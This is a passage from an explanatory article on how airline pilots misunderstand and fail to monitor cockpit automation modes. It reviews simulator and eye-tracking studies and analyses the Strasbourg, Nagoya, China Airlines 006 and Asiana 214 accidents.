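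Pilots did not reliably learn from experience where the gaps in their knowledge were. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the flight. Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots overestimate their understanding, which would mean that surveys such as Wiener's underestimate the problem. Their evidence is indirect because they compared one group's survey answers with another group's performance on deliberately difficult tasks.

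### Other aircraft and other pilots

Wiener's surveys and the 737-300 studies covered Boeing aircraft built on similar principles. Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority and can do more without new instructions. In 1997 they published a collection of surprises that A320 pilots had reported, and in 2000 they published a study in which pilots flew a complete flight on a realistic simulator. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft.

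The kind of mistake appeared to change, however. An error of commission is a wrong action, such as entering a descent angle while the aircraft is in the rate mode. An error of omission is a failure to act when action is needed. On the A320, Sarter and Woods found more opportunities for errors of omission, in which the automation did something undesirable by itself and the pilot intervened late or not at all.

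The 737-300 pilots who forgot to engage a mode also made errors of omission, but they left out a step in instructing the automation, which a pilot can learn as a routine. Intervening in something the automation has started is harder to reduce to a routine, because the pilot has to know what the automation should be doing. The A320 and 737-300 studies used different scenarios, so the change in errors may not be due to the aircraft alone.

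Eddie Racca, the manager of Airbus's human-factors group, told FlightGlobal that reports from the company's instructors indicated that "pilots don't realise the core importance of the flight-mode annunciator". He gave no figures to support the instructors' impressions.

In a larger and more recent test, pilots explained automation surprises instead of predicting them. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, presented 202 airline pilots with written accounts of events in which the automation had worked correctly but done something unexpected, and 178 of them gave usable answers. Each pilot received three of five scenarios and could offer as many explanations as they liked.

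In the easiest scenario, an aircraft turned sharply towards the localizer and flew straight through it. For this scenario, 83% of the pilots gave only sound explanations. They could work out the answer from ordinary flying, because a person flying by hand would also overshoot if they approached the localizer too fast and at too steep an angle.

Fewer pilots could explain events that depended on the automation's rules. In one scenario, a pilot pressed heading select immediately after takeoff to turn away from a hill, but the aircraft continued straight ahead. The automation would not start the turn until the aircraft reached a certain altitude. On most aircraft, the crew can neither see this altitude displayed nor change it. In another scenario, the aircraft had already begun to capture an altitude and did not respond to a new one. For each scenario, about half of the pilots gave explanations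 that were all sound.

The scenarios involving the flight management computer were even harder. In one, a controller changed the runway and the pilot entered the change correctly, but the aircraft kept its heading and never joined the new approach. Changing the runway can leave a break in the stored route, and the aircraft may then hold its last heading. Only 29% of the pilots gave sound explanations throughout. In another scenario, the aircraft missed its required altitudes during a descent in vertical navigation. Only 21% gave sound explanations throughout, and 61% gave none.

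Mauro and colleagues found no relationship between these results and a pilot's rank, years of flying, flight hours or experience with automation. The captains averaged more than 10,000 hours and the first officers about 2,400. Most of the pilots nevertheless rated their knowledge of automation as moderate or large, and only eight rated it as small or very small. This supports Sarter and Woods's suspicion about overconfidence better than their own comparison did, because the same pilots gave both the ratings and the explanations.

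Some of the failures may reflect unfamiliar equipment or a lack of interest, because some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was currently flying and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. The test was also written, so a pilot who could not explain a missed altitude on paper might have dealt with it competently in flight, but would still be poorly placed to anticipate further surprises.

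### Why the gaps remain

Part of the explanation seems to be how airlines teach the automation. Alongside the 1992 survey, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The training taught "recipes", their term for sequences of steps for particular tasks. It ended with a four-hour test flight, on which pilots had to show that they could enter a flight plan, install an approach, fly a holding pattern and perform several other standard operations.

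Pilots learned these recipes quickly. After the first few sessions, they rarely had trouble finding a page or entering data in the right format. Their errors and questions were now about how the system's parts worked together. For example, they asked when lateral navigation would capture a route, or how to choose between several ways of descending. Many still had gaps in this understanding in the last sessions.

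Even correct knowledge could be hard to use. A pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle did in a normal takeoff but not work out what it would do in an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which someone can recite but does not use when a situation calls for it. A recipe can encourage inert knowledge because it links each action to a familiar task, and the pilot can follow it without knowing why the action works.

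Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who had flown a glass cockpit with one who had not, and this held both of them back. The pilot with experience had to wait while the other worked through the basics, and the newcomer sometimes didn't ask questions to avoid slowing the training.

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they relied on recipes more than anyone liked, because they didn't have enough time to teach the systems fully. Airlines were under economic pressure to keep courses short, and when training methods improved, they tended to teach to the same standard in less time. Many taught only a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic, and manufacturers gave different names to modes that did the same thing.

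Line flying teaches pilots only some of what the course leaves out. Few pilots ever abort a takeoff at 40 knots or have to leave an approach mode at once to avoid another aircraft. Some features are also rare in particular regions. For example, the "speed descent" that confused so many pilots in the simulator was seldom used in US airspace. When the computer becomes too confusing, a pilot can go back to the simpler modes on the panel. This is usually sensible, but it doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

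Pilots learn less from surprises than one might expect. After a runway change fails, the pilot may select a heading, join the approach and land without learning about the break in the route. The next change may work because the crew makes it before a point that both approaches share. The computer then seems to the crew to work on some days and fail on others for no reason.

The systems are also too complicated for anyone to learn completely. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the diagrams describing the logic of an automatic flight system typically run to dozens of pages, and even the engineers who created it probably could not easily understand all of it. Pilots have to work with a simplified model, which is safe only if they can do without the parts it leaves out.

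Recipe training could plausibly contribute to the gaps, but none of this research compared pilots who had learned by recipe with pilots who had learned the same aircraft another way. Mauro and colleagues asked pilots where they had learned about automation, and the answers did not predict how well the pilots explained the scenarios. This is only weak evidence about recipe training, since two airlines' courses could both rely on it.

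### What has persisted

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, which makes their figures less prone to self-selection bias. These pilots experienced an automation surprise about three times a year on average, and the consequences were rarely serious. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed in the paper put the aircraft into an undesired state. A pilot can therefore have the gaps in understanding found in laboratory studies and still fly for years with only occasional confusion.

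More recent incident reports contain many of the same problems. *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a dissertation at the Technical University of Vienna, analysed 496 first-hand pilot reports submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 2017 and 2024. The reported problems include flight management system programming errors, departures from required altitudes and routes, and low or unstable approaches. The 737-300 pilots had described programming errors and altitude violations some 25 years before the first of these reports.

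Hörhager selected reports that involved automation failures or errors, and in some of them equipment had failed or degraded. Pilots also choose what to report to NASA. The 496 reports therefore show that crews were still having these difficulties in the 2020s, but not whether they were having them more or less often than in 1992. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many flights had no such incident, and to ask comparable pilots the same questions again, as Hutchins and colleagues did with Wiener's survey.

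## Why do pilots notice the gap so late?

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a gap late, from how the aircraft flies. Crews could discover it within seconds, because the main flight display shows the new label as soon as the automation changes mode.

The delay uses up time that the crew needs to recover. Suppose a pilot at 22,000 feet must reach 10,000 feet in three minutes and selects a descent of 4,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. A minute later, at 18,000 feet, the automation changes to level change mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate drops to 2,500 feet a minute. A pilot who notices immediately needs another 1,500 feet a minute, which the speed brakes might provide, and can warn the controller if they don't. A pilot who notices a minute later, at 15,500 feet, needs to descend at 5,500 feet a minute. One who notices only when the three minutes are up is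 3,000 feet too high.

Pilots have good reasons to watch the aircraft more than the automation. The flight's safety depends directly on altitude and speed, and a pilot can judge these without knowing the rules for changing modes. A gap that matters will usually affect altitude or speed eventually, whatever caused it. But the altimeter and airspeed display show the effects of a wrong setting only after it has taken effect. To notice it earlier, the pilot has to check the displays of the automation's state.

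### What a mode annunciation leaves out

Observability is how easily an observer can extract meaning from the available data. A display can be accurate and complete but still have low observability if it takes a lot of work to interpret.

Woods and colleagues illustrate this with the 1970 explosion on the Apollo 13 spacecraft. They reconstruct a computer display from shortly before, during and after the explosion, and plot the pressure in the oxygen tank on a graph. The sudden change in pressure is obvious on the graph, but the display gave the pressure as one number among many, so a flight controller could detect the change only by remembering the previous number.

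A mode annunciation similarly shows the automation's present state, but not what led to it or what will follow. *Visual INTeraction and Human Effectiveness in the Cockpit, II* (Zon, Neary and colleagues, 2003), the final report of a European research project, describes annunciations as abbreviations of the automation's status that show little of its future behaviour, especially the vertical path. To predict that path, the pilot needs to know the automation's rules.

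There may be too many mode-change rules for pilots to remember. An article in Aviation Today describes a NASA study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, in which researchers counted 289 rules for changes between vertical modes. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them. The researchers also found that similar-looking annunciations could lead to very different flight paths, so a pilot could read an annunciation correctly and still predict the wrong path.

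Annunciations can also change without pilots noticing. Woods and Sarter collected remarks from pilots and others in the industry, one of which was "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." Boeing's main flight display briefly draws a green box around a new annunciation, but 30–40% of changes still go undetected, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Once the box disappears, nothing marks the label as new, so a pilot who glances at it then can tell that the mode has changed only by remembering the old one.

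Cockpit layout adds to the difficulty. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation on Boeing's research, gives the distance between the mode control panel and the annunciations as one reason for poor monitoring. The pilot selects a mode on the panel but has to look at another display to see whether it has engaged.

### How expectation guides looking

On older flight decks, the basic instruments had fixed places on the panel, and pilots learned to scan them in a regular pattern. Zon and colleagues argue that modern displays have upset these patterns. Crews now need specific questions in mind to know what to look for, and those questions come from their mental model of the automation.

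This works well when the pilot's mental model is right. A pilot who knows that the aircraft is about to capture the localizer can look at the annunciation at that moment and see the armed mode become active. But a pilot who doesn't know that a steep descent can end vertical speed mode won't expect the change, and so has no reason to look for it as the airspeed rises.

The psychologist Wickens says visual attention depends on four factors: how much a signal stands out, how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely the observer thinks it is to have changed, and how valuable the information would be. By this account, annunciations are valuable and easy enough to look at, but a pilot who doesn't expect a change is less likely to check them. The pilot will then notice the change only if the signal stands out enough, and the green box evidently often doesn't.

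Expectation affects how well pilots concentrate as well as where they look. People cannot monitor something closely for long, and their performance can fall within 15 minutes. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, cite research in which pilots' minds wandered during monitoring, although the pilots seemed able to suppress this when they expected a short, important period. Saving concentration for such periods uses limited attention efficiently, but it leaves pilots poorly prepared for a change during a part of the flight they expected to be quiet.

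### The 747-400 experiment

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how pilots monitor the automation by recording their eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They first reported the results in 2001 and published them in 2007 as *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while an experimenter acted as the second pilot. Afterwards, each pilot took a test of how well they understood the automation.

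*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that pilots spent an average of 2.5% of their time looking at the mode annunciations. These glances lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Pilots watched the aircraft's altitude, speed and attitude much more closely. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice an automatic mode change.

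The 2.5% would amount to about 90 seconds in an hour's flight. At 0.40 seconds per glance, that is about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds if they were evenly spaced, so the low percentage does not necessarily mean neglect. The pilots probably did not space their glances evenly, and even a pilot who looked this often could misunderstand what the annunciation meant.

To test this, the researchers made the annunciations show a mode that did not belong in that situation three times during the flight, without altering how the aircraft flew. The false modes were a pitch mode during the climb, another pitch mode on the descent path and an autothrottle mode later in the descent. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the annunciations. Only one pilot noticed that the mode was wrong, on one of the three occasions.

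This test was harsh in one respect, because the aircraft kept flying correctly. A pilot who relied on its altitude and speed would have seen no sign of a problem. A pilot might also have seen the odd label and dismissed it as a simulator fault, but the researchers counted any such pilot as having failed to notice it.

The experiment also included a mode that would affect the flight. During cruise, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude in the computer. This put vertical navigation into its altitude-holding submode, VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft would not start down at the top of descent unless the pilot took a further step to restore the path-following submode, VNAV PTH. This resembles the 737-300 crew's missed descent, except that here an annunciation showed the submode responsible.

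According to Mumaw and Billman, four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the path submode before the top of descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the altitude-holding annunciation but did not change the mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand the cause.

Reminding those nine pilots to look at the annunciations would not have been enough. They may have noticed only that vertical navigation was engaged and missed the last three letters, or they may have read the whole label without knowing what it meant for the descent. We cannot tell which from eye movements alone. The knowledge test revealed gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes, so the second explanation is plausible for at least some of them.

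A smaller experiment suggests the first explanation is plausible too. Sarter's review describes a study by Diez and colleagues (2001), who asked five Boeing 777 pilots to fly two scenarios on a desktop simulator of the 747-400. The researchers interrupted them six times and asked what they remembered of the displays. The pilots were good at recalling altitude, airspeed, engine power and position but much worse with the pitch and thrust modes. They could say whether a mode was engaged but not which one, and the submodes of vertical navigation gave them the most trouble. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they remembered correctly.

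Five pilots are too few to be conclusive, and the simulator was of a different aircraft from the one they normally flew. But the pattern fits the nine pilots in the larger experiment, who could have recognised "VNAV" in a short glance and moved on.

### How much pilots look at the annunciations

Other researchers have measured very different amounts of attention to the annunciations. Sarter's review includes a 1999 study by Huettig and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of the pilot flying in an Airbus A340 simulator. Three crews flew between two European airports, and a fourth flew six instrument approaches. On average, the pilots spent 4.7% of the time looking at the annunciations.

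In a NASA simulator, Dill and Young (2015) found that at least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciations for about 12% of the flight. Ten airline crews flew a mix of 40 approach scenarios that included bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances. The flying pilots typically looked at the annunciations once every 9.5 seconds and the monitoring pilots once every 4.1 seconds.

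The two studies measured different things, so their numbers don't directly contradict each other. Dill and Young counted a look by either pilot and studied only approaches, when modes change often and crews expect it. The 747-400 experiment tracked a single pilot over a whole flight. Still, the contrast makes it hard to claim that pilots generally ignore the annunciations. They appear to look more often when they expect changes, so they would be most likely to miss a change at a quieter time.

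Dill and Young also found that the few looks lasting more than eight seconds came when pilots seemed unsure what the annunciation meant. A short look may therefore mean that the pilot understood the annunciation easily, but it may also mean that the pilot saw what they expected and did not read it carefully. The length of a look is a poor measure of understanding unless the researcher also knows what the pilot did next.

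A pilot who doesn't look at something hasn't necessarily missed it. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots can pick up movement at the edge of their vision, such as a rapidly changing altitude, without looking directly at it. A pilot can also look at a display but miss what it shows while listening to a complicated clearance or thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots say and whether they take the right action.

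### Why two pilots may both miss a change

An airliner has two pilots, so the second might catch what the first misses. In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of both. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737NG displays. According to Sarter's review, the researchers recorded 418 mode changes, 247 made by the pilots and 171 by the automation.

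| When a pilot looked at the new annunciation | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 47% |
| Between 10 and 20 seconds after the change | 13% |
| Never | 40% |

Most pilots who checked a mode change did so quickly. If they hadn't checked it within about 20 seconds, they were unlikely to check it at all, even though the new label was still on the display. In that time, an aircraft descending at 3,000 feet a minute would lose 1,000 feet.

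The pilot flying checked 56% of the changes, and the other pilot checked 65%. The overall figure of 40% unchecked is midway between the shares each pilot missed (44% and 35%), so it seems to count the two pilots separately. If so, the share that both missed was smaller, about 15% if they missed changes independently and as much as 35% if they tended to miss the same ones.

Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between how reliably pilots checked changes they had made themselves and how reliably they checked changes the automation made. This complicates the argument about expectation, which would suggest that pilots check their own changes more reliably, but it does not refute it. Many automatic changes, such as levelling off at a selected altitude, are as predictable as those a pilot makes, and a pilot who has just pressed a button may feel too sure of the result to check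 it. A fair test would compare expected changes with unexpected ones, regardless of who or what made them.

Airlines ask pilots to call out mode changes so that both pilots are aware of them. Björklund and colleagues found that crews complied poorly with the procedures for monitoring and calling out modes, but this did not seem to harm the flight path or safety. The crews had other ways of following the automation, most of which did not depend on the annunciations. This is some evidence that a missed annunciation does not always mean a loss of mode awareness. But a simulator flight of about an hour is a small sample, and workarounds that are adequate on a routine flight may not be enough when the automation does something unfamiliar.

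The two pilots' attention can also overlap. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the pilot flying looked less at the primary flight instruments and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot tended to make the same shift instead of watching the primary instruments more to compensate. Jarvis suggests that some monitoring that investigators have called inadequate may have been parallel monitoring, in which both pilots are attentive but watch the same things.

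This overlap may depend on the phase of flight. Sarter's review finds that the two pilots watched different instruments during takeoff and when abandoning a landing, but their monitoring was almost identical on approach. Independent checks would be especially useful on approach, because several mode changes may follow one another closely.

Talking can help a crew share what each pilot has seen. Zon and colleagues recorded Dutch crews in a realistic simulator and found that crews who spoke more performed better, as did those who spoke more in the future tense. A remark such as "it should capture the glideslope in a mile" tells the other pilot what to check and when. This is only a correlation, and good crews may have had more attention to spare for talking. In the same experiment, the researchers corrupted the glideslope signal on an approach to London, so that the aircraft passed through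 the glideslope and stayed at 2,500 feet. During this event, workload was high, and the crews' performance and shared awareness of the situation were poor.

The low rates of checking may also be due to complacency, in which pilots monitor too little because the automation is usually right. But the nine 747-400 pilots who looked at the relevant annunciation had not simply stopped monitoring.

### When the aircraft's behaviour hides the problem

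The aircraft's behaviour reveals a gap late, and sometimes barely at all. An autopilot holding the wings level corrects any tendency to roll. If the cause of the roll grows gradually, the autopilot increases its correction to match, and the aircraft stays level. The pilots see the level flight they wanted, but it doesn't show them how much correction the autopilot is applying.

The autopilot keeps compensating silently until it reaches the limit of the correction it can apply. The aircraft then starts to roll despite the correction, or the autopilot disconnects and the correction disappears. Either way, the pilot takes control when the disturbance is at its largest, with little time to find the cause. Woods and Sarter list a "late or bumpy" transfer of control as one factor that can turn a breakdown between crew and automation into a serious event.

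The fuel leak Norman described was a mild case, because the captain noticed the turned control wheel and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot in time. The China Airlines flight 006 accident, which the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on in 1986, was far more dangerous.

On 19 February 1985, the flight, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost thrust. The left engines were now pushing harder than the right ones, which turned the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way. A pilot flying by hand would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot did not use the rudder in cruise, so it could only turn the control wheel to the left, raising the right wing with the ailerons and spoilers.

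The captain left the autopilot engaged while the flight engineer tried to restart the engine. The autopilot was holding an altitude at which the remaining three engines could not maintain the airspeed. As the aircraft slowed, its control surfaces became less effective, so the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings level. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed, and he did not apply rudder or realise how close the autopilot was to its limit.

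When the autopilot could not turn the wheel any further, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly and regain speed. With too little correction for the uneven thrust, the aircraft rolled steeply and dived into cloud, where the crew could not see the horizon. It fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The captain regained control after it came out of the cloud, at about 9,500 feet, and landed in San Francisco with a badly damaged aircraft. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

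The pilots in this accident knew that an engine had lost thrust and that the autopilot was engaged, so they were not confused about the mode. But they misjudged how much the autopilot was doing to keep the aircraft level, and what would happen when it could do no more. The position of the control wheel was a clue, but they would have had to notice it and connect it with the missing thrust while busy with the engine and the airspeed.

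The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. If the captain had watched the instruments more closely, he would have seen the roll once it began. But by then the autopilot had already applied all the correction it could, and a pilot who disconnected it had to supply the missing rudder at once.

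## How does an unnoticed gap become an accident?

Most gaps only cause a crew to lose some altitude or time. A few have ended in accidents, often with no single failure large enough to explain the outcome. Woods and Sarter call these going-sour accidents, an idea that comes from a 1991 study of incidents in operating rooms. They begin with an event that looks minor and that the crew could recover from. The crew and the automation then make it serious through a series of small actions, omissions and misunderstandings.

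Woods and Sarter suggest a test for recognising a "going sour" accident. If people who review the accident say that all the necessary data was available, and ask why nobody put it together, it was probably of this kind. The test is loose, because people say the same about many accidents once they know how they ended.

"Controlled flight into terrain" describes accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. Woods and Sarter propose calling some of these "managed flight into terrain", because the automation was flying the aircraft and the crew was supervising. The autopilot holds its targets accurately until impact, while the crew believes the aircraft is doing something else, perhaps descending much less steeply.

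Three accidents each mainly involved a different part of the gap. At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew was wrong about what the automation was set up to do. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing, and at San Francisco in 2013, the pilot was wrong about what it would do. Only the Strasbourg aircraft was on autopilot when it hit the ground, so the other two are going-sour accidents but not strictly managed flight into terrain.

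### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The captain, who was flying, had about 160 hours on the A320, and the co-pilot had about 60. Neither had flown a glass-cockpit aircraft before the A320. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

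The captain had planned to use the instrument landing system on runway 23 and then circle to land in the opposite direction, on runway 05. The aircraft was already too high and too fast for a direct approach to runway 05. When the controller warned the captain that he might have to wait for three departing aircraft, the captain changed to the full approach for runway 05, which meant flying away from the airport and turning back. This approach had no glideslope beam, so the crew had to set the rate or angle of descent themselves and check their altitude against their distance from a radio beacon. The captain briefed the new approach and correctly converted its published slope of 5.5% into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

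The controller then shortened the procedure by giving the crew headings back to the start of the final approach, and the captain followed them in heading mode. A single button on the A320 selected either heading with vertical speed or track with flight path angle. In heading mode, any descent figure the captain dialled would therefore set a vertical speed. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before turning towards the runway. The Commission thinks the captain may have put this off because heading mode made it easier to follow the controller's instructions.

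The turn was too tight and took the aircraft inside the approach course, as the co-pilot pointed out twice. Within about 40 seconds, the crew selected two new headings, extended the flaps and landing gear, and started the descent at the right place. But the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Cue available to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | The aircraft leaves 5,000 feet | The mode annunciation changes, but neither pilot calls it out |
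| 44 | The descent rate passes 1,000 feet a minute | The vertical speed display shows the increase |
| About 40 | The descent rate passes 2,000 feet a minute | The vertical speed display turns amber, with its pointer at the end of the scale |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct path | The nose is 7 degrees down and the airspeed is rising |
| 28 | The captain extends the airbrakes | He has seen that the airspeed is high |
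| 18 | The aircraft passes 9 nautical miles from the beacon, about 550 feet too low | The procedure gives a minimum altitude for this distance, but neither pilot checks it |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent | The co-pilot is reporting their position relative to the approach course |
| 1 | The radio altimeter calls out "two hundred" | The ground is 200 feet below |

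The aircraft hit Mont La Bloss with the autopilot still engaged, and 87 people died. It had lost about 2,400 feet in just under a minute. At the intended rate, it would have lost less than 800.

The captain's response to the airspeed shows most clearly how the gap lasted. The steep descent increased the airspeed, and he corrected this with the airbrakes without asking what was causing it. The Commission interprets this as almost total confidence that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. The airbrakes presumably also helped keep the speed below 204 knots, at which the automation would have left vertical speed mode by itself to protect the flaps.

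Nobody knows for certain why the descent was so steep. The Commission rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain dialled 3.3 degrees thinking he was in flight path angle mode, because he had either forgotten to change modes or pressed an identical button nearby, which switched the altitude display to metres. In the other, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. The Commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but did not rule it out.

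Only the first of these explanations is a mode error, although Strasbourg is often described as one. FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an online summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that the Commission found the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's own wording. In both of the leading explanations, the gap was between the 3.3-degree descent the captain expected and the one he had set on the autopilot, which was about four times as fast.

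The displays gave him little help in noticing this. The panel showed the same two digits whether they meant a rate or an angle of descent, and the digits were about three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. Pilots learned to confirm a setting on the main flight display, but it repeated only the selected heading, altitude and speed, not the selected rate or angle of descent. According to the FAA's summary, a later change to the panel added two zeros to vertical speeds, so that 33 became 3300.

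In its list of direct causes, the Commission of Investigation treated the steep descent separately from the crew's failure to notice it. It attributed the failure to several factors, which it did not rank. The pilots communicated little and rarely checked each other's actions. The late change of plan suddenly increased their workload. They concentrated on the aircraft's horizontal position, and the workload led them, in the Commission's words, to "hand over vertical navigation completely to the automatic equipment". The displays were adequate for normal situations but did not warn strongly enough of an error. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system.

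### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was about to land at Nagoya in good visibility. The first officer was flying by hand down the glideslope. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which is just below the thrust lever knobs and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when reducing thrust. This engaged go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above the glideslope.

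At this point the crew could easily have recovered. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission shows that within five seconds the captain pointed out that the first officer had triggered the lever, and then told him to disengage it. But 13 seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The voice recording does not reveal who did this or why. The investigators thought the crew probably wanted the autopilots to bring the aircraft back to the glideslope in land mode.

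Pressing the land mode button alone could not disengage go-around mode. The pilots first had to select another mode for both the aircraft's direction and its vertical path. The investigators inferred that the crew had pressed only the land button, because go-around mode remained engaged. The autopilots were therefore commanding a climb away from the runway while both pilots were trying to land.

The pilot's control wheel moved the elevators, which were hinged to the back of a much larger tail surface, the stabiliser. Both surfaces controlled the aircraft's pitch. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the wheel forward, which lowered the nose. The autopilots could not raise the nose with the elevators while he did this, so they tilted the stabiliser instead. In about 18 seconds, it moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

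For a while, the two surfaces worked against each other and the aircraft descended back towards the glideslope. A captain watching the runway could have concluded that the correction was working. The first officer was pushing harder and harder on the wheel, but the captain could not feel this from his seat. The displays still showed go-around mode, and the captain twice reminded the first officer of it.

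The captain had therefore read the annunciation correctly but seems to have missed the mode's effect on the aircraft, which makes Nagoya different from a simple case of a missed mode change. The investigators gave three possible reasons why he kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had already left go-around mode, or he may have believed from his experience of the Boeing 747 that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilots. They could not tell which was right.

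The A300 did allow pilots to push against the autopilot in some circumstances, such as when the autopilot was capturing the glideslope. The manual warned against doing so in go-around mode, but the investigators found this part hard to understand. They also found that the aircraft did not adequately alert pilots to the stabiliser's movement.

Forty-four seconds after triggering the lever, the first officer disconnected the autopilots. They could no longer move the stabiliser, but it remained near its nose-up limit. He told the captain he still could not push the nose down. As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which on this aircraft raised the nose further.

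The captain took over at about 500 feet. He reduced the thrust, still hoping to land, then applied full thrust to go around. With the stabiliser in the wrong position, the nose rose to more than 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,700 feet and crashed beside the runway 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission began its statement of causes with the accidental use of the lever. In its analysis, it added that the captain was not sufficiently aware of the situation and took over too late, and it attributed the crew's failure to change modes to a lack of understanding of the automatic flight system. The captain still seems not to have known where the stabiliser was when he took control, so the aircraft was not in the state he expected.

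The crash of Atlas Air flight 3591 near Houston on 23 February 2019 began with the same kind of slip. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash* reports that somebody accidentally activated go-around mode on the Boeing 767 cargo aircraft. The first officer became disoriented and put the aircraft into a steep descent, and the captain, as at Nagoya, did not intervene in time. The first officer was mistaken about the aircraft's motion, which shows that an unexpected mode change can lead to an accident even if the crew no longer misunderstands the automation.

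### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to AIN, an aviation news publication, the pilot flying was an experienced A320 captain with 33 hours on the 777. The pilot monitoring him had 3,200 hours on the 777 but had only recently qualified as an instructor.

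The weather was clear, and the crew was making a visual approach, but the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, the 777's equivalent of the 737's level change mode. In this mode, the aircraft flies towards the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set the altitude for an abandoned landing, which was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

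Because the aircraft was in flight level change mode, his action put the autothrottle into hold mode, which he did not expect. In hold mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, as on the 737-300 during takeoff. The pilot lowered the nose and continued by hand towards the runway, with the engines at idle and nothing controlling the airspeed automatically.

Pilots had a name for this behaviour, the "FLCH trap", after the label on the mode's button. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) explains that a pilot sets the autothrottle to hold a speed and then selects flight level change to change altitude. The earlier setting can make the pilot think the autothrottle is still holding the speed.

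The pilot survived and told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. His account is better evidence than the Strasbourg investigators had, although what a pilot learns after a crash may shape his memory of it. The official report, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), attributes his action to a "faulty mental model" of the automation.

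He was also wrong about what the autothrottle was doing, since it was already in hold mode. This mattered because he used that mistaken belief to predict what the autothrottle would do next. A pilot who expects it to add thrust when the aircraft slows to its target speed has no reason to worry while the speed is still above that target, or to find idle thrust levers odd.

The aircraft's speed and position did not reveal the pilot's mistake at first. The aircraft had been too high and too fast, but at about 500 feet above the airport its speed was roughly right and it was close to the correct path. A pilot who glanced at the instruments then could have thought the approach was improving. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the speed was falling rapidly and the aircraft was about to drop below the glidepath. The approach was not stable, as shown by the thrust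 levers, which were still at idle, and the excessive descent rate. By the time the crew decided to go around, the aircraft no longer had the performance to do it.

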